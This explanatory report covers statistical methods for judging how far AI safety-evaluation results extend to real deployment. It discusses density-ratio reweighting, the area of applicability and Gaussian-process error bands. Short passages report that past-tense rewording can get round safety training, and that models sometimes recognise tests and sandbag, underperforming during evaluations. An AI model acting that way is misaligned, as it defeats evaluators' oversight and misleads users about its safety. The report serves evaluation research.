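# Measuring how far AI deployment lies outside safety evaluation coverage

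## What it means for deployment to lie outside what was tested

AI developers usually run safety evaluations on a model before releasing it. In a typical evaluation, evaluators send the model a fixed set of prompts, grade the answers and report how often the model did something harmful. Other evaluations measure capabilities that could become dangerous, such as the length of software tasks the model can complete on its own. Developers rely partly on these results when they decide whether to release the model. After release, users send the model prompts that were not in the evaluations.

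*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and real-world behaviour. In one example, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. These models made errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet scored close to more reliable models on benchmarks. A simpler example is that putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get around a model's safety training.

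A gap of this kind raises two questions: how far the conditions of use are from the conditions evaluators tested, and how much that distance should widen the error band around the test result. Measuring the distance is often feasible, but turning it into an error band requires assumptions about how the model behaves in untested conditions. The available methods differ mostly in these assumptions.

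### Distributions, intervals and two meanings of "coverage"

The evaluation distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs in testing, and the deployment distribution describes the same for real use. If evaluators drew their prompts at random from real use, the two would match, and ordinary sampling statistics would be enough to estimate how often the model fails in use. The two usually differ, often for good reason. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) points out that evaluators choose difficult, severe or adversarial prompts to see how the model holds up under stress. The failure rate on such a set is a poor estimate of the failure rate in everyday use.

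The natural error band for a quantity that will be observed later, such as the failure rate in the first month after release, is a prediction interval. This is a range calculated to contain the future value with a stated probability, such as 90%. That probability depends on assumptions, most often that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones.

Evaluators can make uncertainty intervals too narrow even when the distribution of questions does not change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its February 2026 *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the broader universe of similar questions. Estimates of the broader accuracy need wider intervals because the benchmark's questions are only a sample. Those wider intervals account for other questions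 of the same sort, but not for the different sorts of questions that may make up most of a deployment.

Two research communities use the word "coverage" for different things, which causes confusion. Evaluation coverage is the range of inputs and difficulty levels that an evaluation tested. Williams and colleagues use this sense when they call the coverage of existing evaluations insufficient, as does *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), which coins "threat-model coverage gap" for the distance between the population testers planned for and the population a system serves. Interval coverage, a statistician's term, is how often a prediction interval contains the true value. If a forecaster issues a hundred 90% intervals and 88 contain the outcome, the interval coverage is 88%. Intervals based on an evaluation limited to English chat could have excellent interval coverage for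 English chat and very poor interval coverage for everything else people do with the model.

### A worked example: 1,000 test prompts

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 900 ordinary chat prompts and 100 coding requests. The model fails on 9 of the chat prompts (1%) and 5 of the coding requests (5%), so its overall test failure rate is 1.4%. After release, 40% of use is chat, 50% is coding, and 10% is agentic tasks, which the evaluator never tested. In agentic tasks, the model carries out a series of actions with tools such as a browser or a file system.

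The example uses 1% and 5% as the model's exact failure rates. In practice, sampling error would leave the coding rate quite uncertain if it were estimated from five failures in a hundred prompts.

| Kind of input | Share of test | Share of deployment | Density ratio | Failure rate | Contribution to deployment failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90% | 40% | 0.44 | 1% | 0.4 points |
| Coding | 10% | 50% | 5 | 5% | 2.5 points |
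| Agentic tasks | 0% | 10% | infinite | unknown | 0 to 10 points |

The density ratio is how many times more common an input is in deployment than in evaluation. For chat it is 40% divided by 90%, or 0.44, and for coding 50% divided by 10%, or 5. To correct the test result for the changed mix, the evaluator weights each test prompt by its density ratio. The 9 chat failures then count as 4 and the 5 coding failures as 25, which makes 29 per 1,000, or 2.9%. That is about twice the reported rate, even though the model fails on each tested kind of prompt exactly as often as it did in the test.

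The general formula is short. Let E(x) be the share of input x in the evaluation, D(x) its share in deployment, and f(x) the chance that the model fails on it. The deployment failure rate is the sum of D(x) · f(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by E(x) gives

sum of E(x) · [D(x) / E(x)] · f(x),

which is an average over the evaluation distribution with the density ratio as the weight. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) calls the derivation "a classic trick".

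The trick works only if f(x) is the same in testing and in use. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each outcome given an input does not. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits the idea to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. A standard example, also used in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), is two hospitals that treat very different mixes of patients, though the same symptoms point to the same disease in both. *JAWS* (2022), a paper on auditing predictions under covariate shift, describes the assumption as strong but common.

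Reweighting makes the estimate less precise even where the assumption holds. One more coding failure in the test would have raised the raw failure rate by 0.1 percentage points and the reweighted rate by 0.5. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that with more extreme ratios, a result can depend on a single data point. After reweighting, the 1,000 prompts therefore carry only as much information as a smaller number of equally weighted prompts, called the effective sample size.

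### The untested tenth

Agentic tasks make up 10% of deployment and 0% of the evaluation, so their density ratio is infinite. This is a support gap, meaning that a kind of input occurs in deployment but never in evaluation. Reweighting the test results cannot help, because none of them come from agentic tasks. The evaluator can only bound the effect of these tasks. Their failure rate is between 0% and 100%, and they are 10% of deployment, so they add between 0 and 10 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The true overall rate therefore lies between 2.9% and 12.9%.

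That range has no probability attached, so it is not a prediction interval, and nothing in the test makes 3% more likely than 12%. Its width equals the share of deployment that the evaluator did not test, so testing another 100,000 chat and coding prompts would not narrow it. A tenth of use lies outside the test and the range widens by ten points, so in this simplest case the two opening questions have the same answer.

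Analysts often rescale their weights to average 1, which can easily hide the gap by accident. Here, that means dividing the 29 weighted failures by the total weight of 900 instead of by 1,000 prompts. The result, 3.2%, is an estimate for the whole deployment only if agentic tasks fail as often as the tested kinds do on average.

An evaluator who wants a narrower range has to make an assumption of this kind and should state it openly. If agentic tasks fail no more often than coding prompts, they add at most 0.5 points, and the upper limit drops from 12.9% to 3.4%. If they may fail up to four times as often, the upper limit is 4.9%. The test provides no evidence for choosing between these two assumptions. Kaur (2026) makes the same point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* about the extreme case, where nearly all use falls in a region that the test barely covers. Kaur argues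 that even a test with no failures then puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use, unless the evaluator adds an assumption that links the distributions of test prompts and actual use.

Safety results in one language may not carry over to another. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared how vulnerable several models were to harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. GPT-4o Mini's vulnerability score rose from 0.18 in English to 0.41 in Yoruba. Aya 101's score fell by 0.35, which the paper attributes to the model's very poor grasp of Yoruba rather than to greater safety. An evaluator with only the English results could not have known whether a model's score would be higher or lower in Yoruba.

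A medical case is more worrying, although the study is small, with 128 responses on three conditions. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) tested six models on clinical questions in English and in Hausa, a West African language. All six answered competently in English. A frontier model also followed the guidelines in Hausa, but the kind of model that clinics with few resources can deploy did not do so reliably. The paper calls a safety claim that rests on the wrong tests "not false so much as inapplicable". An evaluator could easily miss this gap by filing every prompt under "medical questions", because that category would appear in both the test and the deployment, with an ordinary density ratio and no visible support gap.

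### When the model responds differently to the same input

The changed mix and the support gap both concern which inputs occur. A separate problem is that the failure rate on a given kind of input can change between testing and use. Suppose the model fails on 5% of coding prompts in the test but on 8% in deployment. Coding then contributes 4 percentage points to the overall failure rate instead of 2.5, and the tested kinds together contribute 4.4. The density ratios would stay the same, so checking them would not reveal the change.

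One cause is that the deployed system differs from the tested one. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* mentions quantisation, which compresses a model to run on cheaper hardware, and evaluators may have tested only the uncompressed version. Another cause is evaluation awareness, where a model can tell, or reasons, that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, and that in some experiments models have underperformed during evaluations, known as sandbagging.

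How to classify evaluation awareness is debatable. If the weights and settings stay fixed, the probability of each response depends only on the full input, so it is the same for identical inputs in testing and deployment. Systematic differences in behavior come from details of the input that the evaluator's labels leave out. For example, two prompts may both be labeled "coding" while only one reads like an exam question. If the inputs are described completely, covariate shift holds, but there is a support gap because real requests without the marks of a test never occurred in the evaluation. Evaluators therefore need more realistic test prompts, since reweighting obviously artificial ones cannot fill this gap.

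### From labels to distances

It is generally hard to decide how finely to describe inputs. People rarely type the same long prompt twice, so if every distinct text counts as its own kind of input, almost all of deployment falls in a support gap. If inputs are instead sorted under three broad labels, most of the gaps go unnoticed.

Researchers often compromise by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that those with similar meanings lie close together. Evaluators can measure how far a new prompt lies from the nearest tested one, or estimate a density ratio for a neighbourhood of similar prompts. Kaur uses embeddings to compare benchmarks of harmful requests with real conversations.

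A model may behave differently on two prompts that mean nearly the same thing. For example, it may refuse a harmful request but answer the past-tense version, even though the two would presumably have nearby embeddings. Any error band that depends on embedding distance can miss such differences.

### New inputs and harder tasks

Agentic tasks and questions in Hausa lie outside a test because they are different kinds of input from those it includes. Deployment can also involve harder tasks than the test does, when a model is more capable than the test's hardest tasks can measure.

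The clearest example comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. To estimate this, METR runs the model on over a hundred software tasks and fits a curve of success against task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. If a model completes nearly every task in a suite, its horizon is clearly long, but the scores can't show how long, because a horizon of 40 hours would produce much the same scores as one of 400.

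METR has since extended its tests, adding far longer and more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This moves the limit but does not remove it. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

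Gaps in the kinds of use tested and gaps in the difficulty tested need different remedies. An evaluator who left out agentic tasks can write some. Tasks at the edge of a model's ability are much harder to produce, because someone has to design them and human experts may need days or weeks to show how long each one takes. However, tasks can be ordered by difficulty, with a 32-hour task above a 16-hour one, while languages such as Hausa and English have no comparable order. An evaluator can therefore at least extend a fitted curve past the most difficult task measured, assuming the curve keeps its shape.

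A model can move in both directions at once, because people find new uses for a more capable model. Williams and colleagues caution that recent traffic may not match how people will use a stronger successor, and that their forecasts are not evidence of robustness to sudden jumps in capability. In the 1,000-prompt example, the agentic tasks may have been missing from the test because earlier models were too weak for people to give them such work.

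## Maps of the environment: the dissimilarity index and the area of applicability

Ecologists who map soils, forests or wildlife face much the same problem as the evaluator with the untested agentic tasks. They sample a limited number of field sites and train a machine-learning model to predict, say, the number of plant species from variables such as temperature and rainfall. They then use the model to make a prediction for every point on the map, including points in environments that nobody sampled. One global map of nematodes, a group of tiny worms, shows predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, although its training data included no samples from either.

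Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a way to mark the parts of such a map where readers can expect the model's reported error to hold. For each location, they measure how much the environment differs from the most similar environment in the training data. They call this measure the dissimilarity index, and they call the region where it stays below a threshold the area of applicability. Earlier mapmakers often assumed that their models applied to the whole map, though many left Antarctica blank because it clearly differed from the places they had sampled. Such judgement works less well where every variable has an ordinary value but the combination is new.

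### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists had already worked on this problem for quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) models, which predict a compound's properties from its molecular structure. A model trained on one family of molecules may be useless for another, so chemists define an applicability domain, the range of compounds for which they trust the predictions. In *waywiser*, a paper on software for checking spatial models, Mahoney (2023) places the area of applicability in this tradition.

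The simplest way to define a domain is to record the lowest and highest training value of each variable. Another is to draw a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the training data. Meyer and Pebesma object that these methods overlook gaps inside the data. Suppose every field site is either cold and wet or hot and dry. A cold, dry place lies within both ranges, and a mild place halfway between the two groups lies inside the hull, but in both cases the distance to the nearest sample is large.

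Distance is useful here only if errors tend to grow with it. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that, for several types of model, errors on held-out data generally rose as the data became less similar to the training set.

### Calculating the index

The calculation has four steps:

1. For each predictor, subtract the training average and divide by the standard deviation. This puts degrees and millimetres on a common scale.
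2. Multiply each predictor by its importance in the model. Meyer and Pebesma estimate importance by shuffling one predictor's values at random and recording how much the model's error grows.
3. Measure the straight-line distance from the new location to every training point, in the space of weighted predictors, and keep the shortest.
4. Divide that distance by the average distance between all pairs of training points.

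In the paper's example, the new location is 2.46 units from its nearest training point and the average distance between training points is 2.29, so the index is 2.46 / 2.29 = 1.07. An index of 0 means that some training point has exactly the same predictor values as the new location. An index above 1 means that the new location is further from its nearest training point than training points are from each other on average.

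The weights make a considerable difference. In a case study with 19 climate variables, importance ranged from 1.5 to 12, so a gap of one standard deviation in the most important variable counted eight times as much as the same gap in the least important. The index correlated with the model's true error across the map at 0.71 with weights and 0.62 without them.

### Setting the threshold

Meyer and Pebesma take the threshold from cross-validation, a standard way to estimate a model's error. The analyst divides the training data into groups called folds, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every fold to get an average error. That error describes predictions made at the distance between each point and its nearest neighbour in another fold, so Meyer and Pebesma use this distance to calculate each training point's dissimilarity index. They assume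 that the cross-validation error also holds for new locations with a similar index.

They tested this assumption on 972 simulated mapping tasks. They constructed 81 artificial variables across Europe from real climate data, so they knew the true value everywhere. They sampled each variable at 25, 50, 75 and 100 random sites, three times for each sample size, and trained a model on each sample. Of the six thresholds they tried, the best was the 0.95 quantile, the value that 95% of the training points stay below. Inside the resulting area, the true error differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average. Outside it, the true error was much higher.

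The journal version, *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021), uses a different threshold, the largest index among the training points after removing outliers. A point is an outlier if its index exceeds the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The table shows both versions of a case study with 50 random field sites and a variable that runs from 0 to 1. Errors are root mean square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.

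| | 2020 preprint | 2021 article |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for the threshold | 0.95 quantile | Maximum without outliers |
| Threshold in the case study | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Cross-validation error | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| True error inside the area | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| True error outside the area | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The choice of rule made little difference here, since the error outside the area was more than five times the error inside under either rule. Meyer's group distributes the method in CAST, a free package for the programming language R. The package still uses the 2021 rule, according to its manual, *'caret' Applications for Spatial-Temporal Models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2026). Mahoney's independent program uses the same rule but gets slightly higher thresholds because it rescales the data separately within each fold.

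The way analysts form the folds matters more. Meyer and Pebesma also simulated 500 field sites in 50 tight clusters. When they assigned sites to folds at random, nearly every site had a close neighbour in another fold. The area of applicability was small, and the true error inside it was 0.022, compared with a cross-validation estimate of 0.019. When they left out whole clusters instead, the area was much larger, and the true error inside it was 0.046, more than a quarter above the estimate of 0.036.

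A mapmaker can thus report a small error for a small area or a larger error for a larger area, but it is a mistake to report the small error for the whole map. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a reanalysis of global nematode mapping in which the model appeared to explain 46% of the variation in nematode numbers when tested with random folds, but only 19% when the folds were separated in space.

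### Why random forest intervals miss the problem

Many of these maps already come with uncertainty estimates, often from the same random forest that makes the predictions. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts locations by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the temperature is above 20 degrees, and predicts the average value of the training points with the same answers. Analysts can use the spread of the trees' predictions as a prediction interval.

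Suppose the hottest training site was at 30 degrees. None of the trees can separate 35 degrees from 50, because there was no training data above 30. If nothing else differs, each tree returns the same value for both temperatures, so the spread between trees is the same and the interval is equally wide. Meyer and Pebesma illustrate this with a single predictor. Beyond the last training point, the interval continues at constant width and the true curve leaves it. In linear regression, by contrast, the interval widens away from the centre of the data, though it is valid only if the relationship is a straight line.

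The same failure appeared on the simulated map of Europe. The spread among the forest's 500 trees had a very different pattern from the true errors, whereas the dissimilarity index was high in the Alps and on Norway's west coast, where the training data contained nothing similar. Agreement among the trees is weak evidence of accuracy in such places, because none of them was trained on similar data. Meyer and Pebesma still recommend publishing the intervals alongside the index, because the spread shows where predictions are sensitive to small changes in the training data.

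### Counting the neighbours

The index depends on a single training point, so one isolated sample counts as much as a dense group at the same distance. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, therefore count the training points within the threshold distance of a new location and call this count the local point density. A count of zero means the location is outside the area of applicability. They compare the role of the local point density to that of the kriging variance, an older measure of uncertainty that depends on where the samples lie.

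In two simulations with 100 field sites each, the count predicted errors better than the index did. Schumacher and colleagues fitted one curve to estimate error from the index and another to estimate it from the count. With randomly placed sites, the index curve explained 57% of the variation in true error and the count curve 74%. With clustered sites, the figures were 40% and 71%. Locations inside the area of applicability but with few neighbours had larger errors than cross-validation estimated.

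They also mapped plant species in South America from 703 real sites. The index was low in the western Amazon, which alone would suggest that the predictions there were reliable, but only a few similar training points supported them. CAST can optionally calculate the number of similar training points, but it still draws the boundary using only the nearest one.

### From a boundary to an error band

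The area of applicability gives a yes-or-no answer, but a user may want to know how much the error grows with distance. Meyer and Pebesma estimate this from the cross-validation results. They sort the training points by index, calculate the error in a window that slides along the index, and fit a curve that can only rise. The curve gives an expected error for each location on the map.

Ordinary folds contain few large distances, so the curve soon ends for lack of data. To extend it, Meyer and Pebesma repeat the cross-validation with folds that differ more and more from each other, so the model must predict for less familiar conditions. In the clustered case study, this extended the curve from an index of 0.50 to 0.79. Beyond that point the training data contain no comparable distances, and the method gives no error estimate. Similarly, the evaluator in the 1,000-prompt example could reweight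 the tested kinds of prompt but could not estimate a failure rate for agentic tasks.

Even within its range, the curve often predicted error poorly. It fitted the case study well, but across the 972 simulations its estimates explained, on average, only 21% of the variation in true error inside the area of applicability. The evidence for the boundary is therefore stronger than the evidence for the error band.

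### Objections and replies

Meyer and Pebesma claim that when the index is high, nobody can know a prediction's error without further data. The error may be small, and they give an example in which a prediction far from the data happens to be nearly right. A prediction with a low index can still be inaccurate. If a map predicts soil properties from climate alone, a ploughed field and a forest with the same climate have an index of 0 relative to each other, however different their soils are. Meyer and Pebesma call the area of applicability a precondition for reliable predictions rather than a guarantee.

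The result also depends on which predictors are used and how they are treated. Taking the logarithm of rainfall leaves a random forest's predictions unchanged but can strongly alter the distances and therefore the area. Meyer and Pebesma also concede that weighting by importance has no formal statistical justification. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) raises a related objection to local point density, which it considers better suited to diagnosing one model than to validating models in general because the count depends on that model's weights. Schumacher and colleagues regard this dependence as reasonable because gaps in the rainfall data should matter more for a model that relies heavily on rainfall.

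The supporting tests are also rather favourable to the method. In the simulations, the predictors almost completely determined the outcome, so most errors came from missing data. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between index and error where the predictors are poor. Linnenbrink and colleagues instead simulated forest biomass in the Amazon, using 28 predictors. When the model had to predict for a new region, every form of cross-validation they tried overestimated accuracy across the whole map. Restricting the comparison to the area of applicability brought the estimates closer to the true accuracy. Meyer is an author of all these studies, so tests by other groups would be more convincing.

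Wadoux and colleagues argued in 2021 that mapmakers should instead check their maps against a random sample of the whole mapped area. Linnenbrink and colleagues agree that only such a sample gives an unbiased estimate, and recommend cross-validation for the many cases where none exists. Sampling a remote forest at random may be impractical, but an AI developer can draw random prompts from real traffic once a model is in use. Before release, the new model has no traffic, so the developer needs a substitute.

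### What a transfer to prompts would require

To apply the method to a safety evaluation, an evaluator would treat tested prompts as the field sites and deployment prompts as the rest of the map, and would predict whether the AI model fails on each prompt. Prompts have no temperature or rainfall, so an embedding would have to replace those predictors. The distance calculation would then work as before.

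The importance weights are harder to replace. In Meyer and Pebesma's method, they come from a model that predicts the mapped quantity, but an ordinary safety evaluation includes no model that predicts failures. The evaluator would have to train one on the tested prompts' embeddings and results. Cross-validating that model would supply the threshold, and the error inside the area of applicability would be the model's error in predicting failures.

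Environmental scientists have already calculated an area of applicability using embeddings of satellite images. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues, 2026) describes each ten-metre square of a Romanian mountain range with 128 numbers from an image model, along with features such as altitude and distance to roads. The individual numbers have no direct physical meaning, but the model that detects old-growth forest assigns an importance to each one. The researchers use these importances as weights to calculate the area of applicability across the Carpathians.

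They had 1,016 examples of old-growth forest and 3,837 of other forest. The evaluator in the 1,000-prompt example has only 14 failures, so weights estimated from them for hundreds of embedding dimensions would be mostly noise. Even with more data, the weights can only reflect differences that occur in the test. If every tested prompt is in English, the second model cannot learn whether language affects failures. It might give language almost no weight, and a Hausa prompt could then appear close to its English translation.

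CAST allows equal weights when no prediction model is available. Every dimension of the embedding would then count the same, whether or not it is related to failures. *Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models via Collaborative Filtering* (2025) paired each question in one task from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with its nearest neighbour by embedding. It found no obvious relationship between how close two questions were in meaning and how similar the models' results on them were. Equal weights depend on this relationship, so the finding gives some reason to doubt them, though it covers only one task and concerns correct answers rather than safety.

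Two other approaches avoid explicit weights. Meyer and Pebesma mention chemists who measured distance between molecules using a neural network's internal representations of them. An evaluator with access to a language model's internals could try the same with prompts, although a representation useful for producing text might not separate safe prompts from risky ones. *On the use of adversarial validation for quantifying dissimilarity* (2024) trains a classifier to tell field samples from the locations where a map needs predictions. The more accurate the classifier, the more the two sets differ. An evaluator could easily apply this method to test prompts and real traffic, but the classifier might rely on differences, such as punctuation, that don't affect safety.

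No one appears to have published an area of applicability for prompts. The closest attempt is *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026). A language model can pass a prompt several times and fail it later, so the paper investigates whether embeddings and neighbouring prompts can help identify which apparently safe prompts would fail if run more often. The aim is to choose which prompts to test further, so the paper doesn't set a boundary beyond which a measured failure rate stops applying.

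Meyer and Pebesma recommend using their index in a similar way, to send the next field team to the environments that differ most from those already sampled. An evaluator could choose new test prompts this way even if the weights in the distance measure are doubtful. If the measure is bad, choosing prompts with it would waste some of the testing budget, but using it to draw the boundary of test coverage could lead the evaluator to declare untested prompts safe.

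## Gaussian processes and kriging: error bands that widen with distance

Meyer and Pebesma's error curve ends at the largest distance that cross-validation can produce. Kriging, an older method from mining, gives an error band at any distance from the data. The South African mining engineer Danie Krige wanted to estimate the distribution of gold in the Witwatersrand reef from a few boreholes, and the French mathematician Georges Matheron developed Krige's approach into a formal theory in the 1960s. Kriging estimates the gold concentration at an undrilled spot as a weighted average of the samples. Nearby samples get more weight, but samples close to each other each get less because their information overlaps.

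Outside geology, kriging is usually called Gaussian process regression. Its inputs can be places, but also the sizes of language models or embeddings of prompts. With prompts as inputs, an evaluator would get a narrow error band near the tested prompts and a wider one further away.

### The variogram and the kernel

To find out how quickly grades change with distance, a geologist can take all pairs of samples about 10 metres apart, square the difference in grade within each pair, and halve the average. Some definitions leave out the halving. Repeating this for 20 metres, 30 metres and so on gives the variogram, a curve of typical difference against distance. The curve usually starts low and rises, then levels off at the distance where one sample no longer helps predict the other.

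A Gaussian process treats the unknown value at every input as a random variable, and assumes that the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The kernel, k(x, x′), is a function that gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(d) = σ² · exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here d is the distance between the inputs and σ is the prior standard deviation, the uncertainty before any test. The length scale, ℓ, is roughly how far apart two inputs must be before their values can differ much. The variogram at distance d equals σ² − k(d), so it contains the same information as the kernel.

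Suppose an evaluator has tested n inputs and recorded the results in a list y. K is the matrix of covariances between the tested inputs, k\* lists the covariances between a new input and each tested one, s² is the variance of the noise in each result, and I is the identity matrix. With a prior mean of zero, the standard formulas, as the textbook chapter *Regression* derives them, are:

predicted mean = k\*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

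predicted variance = σ² − k\*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k\*

The mean is a weighted sum of the test results. The variance starts at its prior value, and the second term subtracts the uncertainty about the new input that the tests remove. Geologists call the noise term the nugget. A Gaussian process fitted to language model results needs one too, since a model can pass a prompt once and fail it the next time.

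### One tested point

With a single noise-free test and a prior standard deviation of 1, the predicted mean at distance d from the test is k(d) · y, where k(d) is the covariance and y is the test result. The variance is 1 − k(d)². At distance 1 with a length scale of 1, the covariance is exp(−½) = 0.61, so the variance is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63 and the standard deviation is 0.80. If the test result was 2, the predicted mean is 1.21.

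| Distance from the tested point | Standard deviation, length scale 1 | Standard deviation, length scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

With a length scale of 1, the band is as wide at distance 3 as it would be without any test, and it is no wider at distance 300. The predicted mean also returns to its prior value. *Gaussian Process Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes this as somewhat comforting, because extrapolations from a fitted polynomial can be far more erratic.

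Suppose a safety evaluator assumes before testing that failure rates are around 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Far from the tests, the 95% band will run from about 0% to 4%, whether the new inputs are agentic tasks or medical questions in Hausa. This band is narrower than the 0% to 100% range the evaluator could give for agentic tasks in the 1,000-prompt example, but only because of the prior.

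The length scale matters just as much closer to the data. Doubling it cuts the standard deviation at distance 1 from 0.80 to 0.47, even though the test and its result are unchanged. Evaluators can estimate the length scale by choosing the settings that give the observed results the highest probability. *Regression* illustrates this with points generated at a length scale of 1 and a noise level of 0.1. Fitting with a length scale of 0.3 gave an estimated noise level of almost zero and bands that widened rapidly between points. A length scale of 3 gave a slowly varying curve and an estimated noise level of 0.89. The correct settings gave the observed points a clearly higher probability than either alternative. This method uses only the tested inputs, so it cannot check whether the same length scale applies elsewhere.

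### When a result is surprising

The test results, y, appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. If the kernel settings are fixed, the width of the band depends on where the tests were, not on their results. An evaluator can therefore work out how much a set of tests would narrow the band before running any of them. However, a surprising result has the same effect on the width as an expected one.

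When two tested prompts are half a length scale apart, again with a prior standard deviation of 1 and no noise, the predicted standard deviation midway between them is 0.04, whatever their results. That seems reasonable if the results were 0.1 and 0.2, but less so if they were −2 and 2, because under this kernel such a large difference between such close points is an event of more than eight standard deviations.

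The remedy is to refit the kernel. *Gaussian Process Regression* derives the best-fitting prior variance as yᵀC⁻¹y / n, where y is the vector of test results, n is the number of results, and C is the matrix of correlations between the tested inputs. For results of −2 and 2, the prior standard deviation rises from 1 to 5.8, so every band becomes almost six times as wide.

Refitting can also narrow the bands. With results of 0.1 and 0.2, the prior standard deviation falls to 0.18, so two uneventful tests of similar prompts would make the evaluator more confident about every other prompt, however distant. If the evaluator assumes a prior mean of zero failures and observes none, the formula gives a variance of exactly zero, and the band has no width anywhere. A prior distribution on the variance would prevent this, but the evaluator would have to choose that distribution too.

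### Predicting learning curves

Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, used a Gaussian process to predict language models' performance without training the models. They worked with learning curves, which show how a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls during training. Researchers can use a set of these curves to fit a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to the amount of computation. They usually train many models to do this, which is expensive.

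They used nanoGPT, a minimal version of the GPT design meant for teaching, to train 30 small models in a grid of five widths and six depths, from 8 to 48 layers. Each learning curve had 11 points. In their Gaussian process, all the curves vary around a shared average curve, which is also drawn from a Gaussian process. Each width has a hidden variable, learned from the data, so that curves for one width can inform predictions for another.

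Schram and colleagues withheld some of the curves and predicted them from the rest, using three splits. On the split called T1, which withheld the five largest models, the average error in loss was 0.12 over the whole curve and 0.05 at its last point. A simpler hierarchical Gaussian process had errors of 0.18 and 0.12, and Bayesian neural networks, which had too little data to learn from, had errors of 2.7 or more. The 0.05 error is small, but it is close to the 0.07 difference in final loss between the two deepest models of the greatest width.

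To score the bands, they used the negative log predictive density. For a true value y, predicted mean m and predicted variance v, it is

½ log(2πv) + (y − m)² / 2v,

averaged over the predictions. Lower is better. A value far outside a narrow band is penalised heavily, and an unnecessarily wide band is penalised too. For comparison, the table includes the approximate score of a band of constant width, set with hindsight to match the size of the actual errors.

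| Split | Share of full training compute | Average error in loss | Score of the bands | Score of a constant band | Predicted slope of scaling law (actual: −0.056) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quad | 21% | 0.12 | 2.58 | −0.3 | −0.043 ± 0.002 |
| Tri | 34% | 0.10 | 0.87 | −0.5 | −0.052 ± 0.005 |
| T1 | 85% | 0.12 | 0.80 | −0.2 | −0.059 ± 0.006 |

On all three splits, the Gaussian process bands scored worse than the constant band would have. The score does not directly show whether they were too narrow or too wide. But the Quad bands were probably too narrow, because to reach 2.58 through excess width alone they would have needed a standard deviation above 5, when the models' final losses were around 3. None of these scores measures interval coverage.

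The bands also depended on which roles width and depth played in the model. Schram and colleagues argue that the two can swap roles, and the average errors did remain similar after the swap. But the T1 score improved from 0.80 to −0.88, about as good as a constant band for the errors in that run.

The scaling law slopes also show that agreement between runs of the same method is not an error band, for much the same reason that agreement between the trees of a random forest is not. Over ten runs, the split that used the least compute gave the most consistent slope, with a spread of 0.002. It was also the least accurate, missing the actual slope by 0.013, more than six times the spread.

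The predicted variance was more useful for deciding which model to train next. Choosing the most uncertain curve each time gave more consistent scaling laws than choosing at random, and needed less computation than starting with the largest models. However, this method ignores how much computation each model needs. Above a certain compute budget, using the same computation to train more small models gave a lower average error, though with more variation.

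The main obstacle to forecasting frontier models is that the forecasting model relies on a fixed list of widths and depths. It cannot make predictions for a width missing from its training data, and for a missing depth it would only average the nearest known ones. Even the largest withheld models combined a width and a depth from the list. A developer's next model may be larger than anything on the list and may also differ in design.

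### Choosing safety tests

Gaussian processes have been used more directly to choose which prompts to test. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) fitted one to past results to pick the prompts most likely to make a model fail. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind, also estimates the overall failure rate on a benchmark from a small number of tests.

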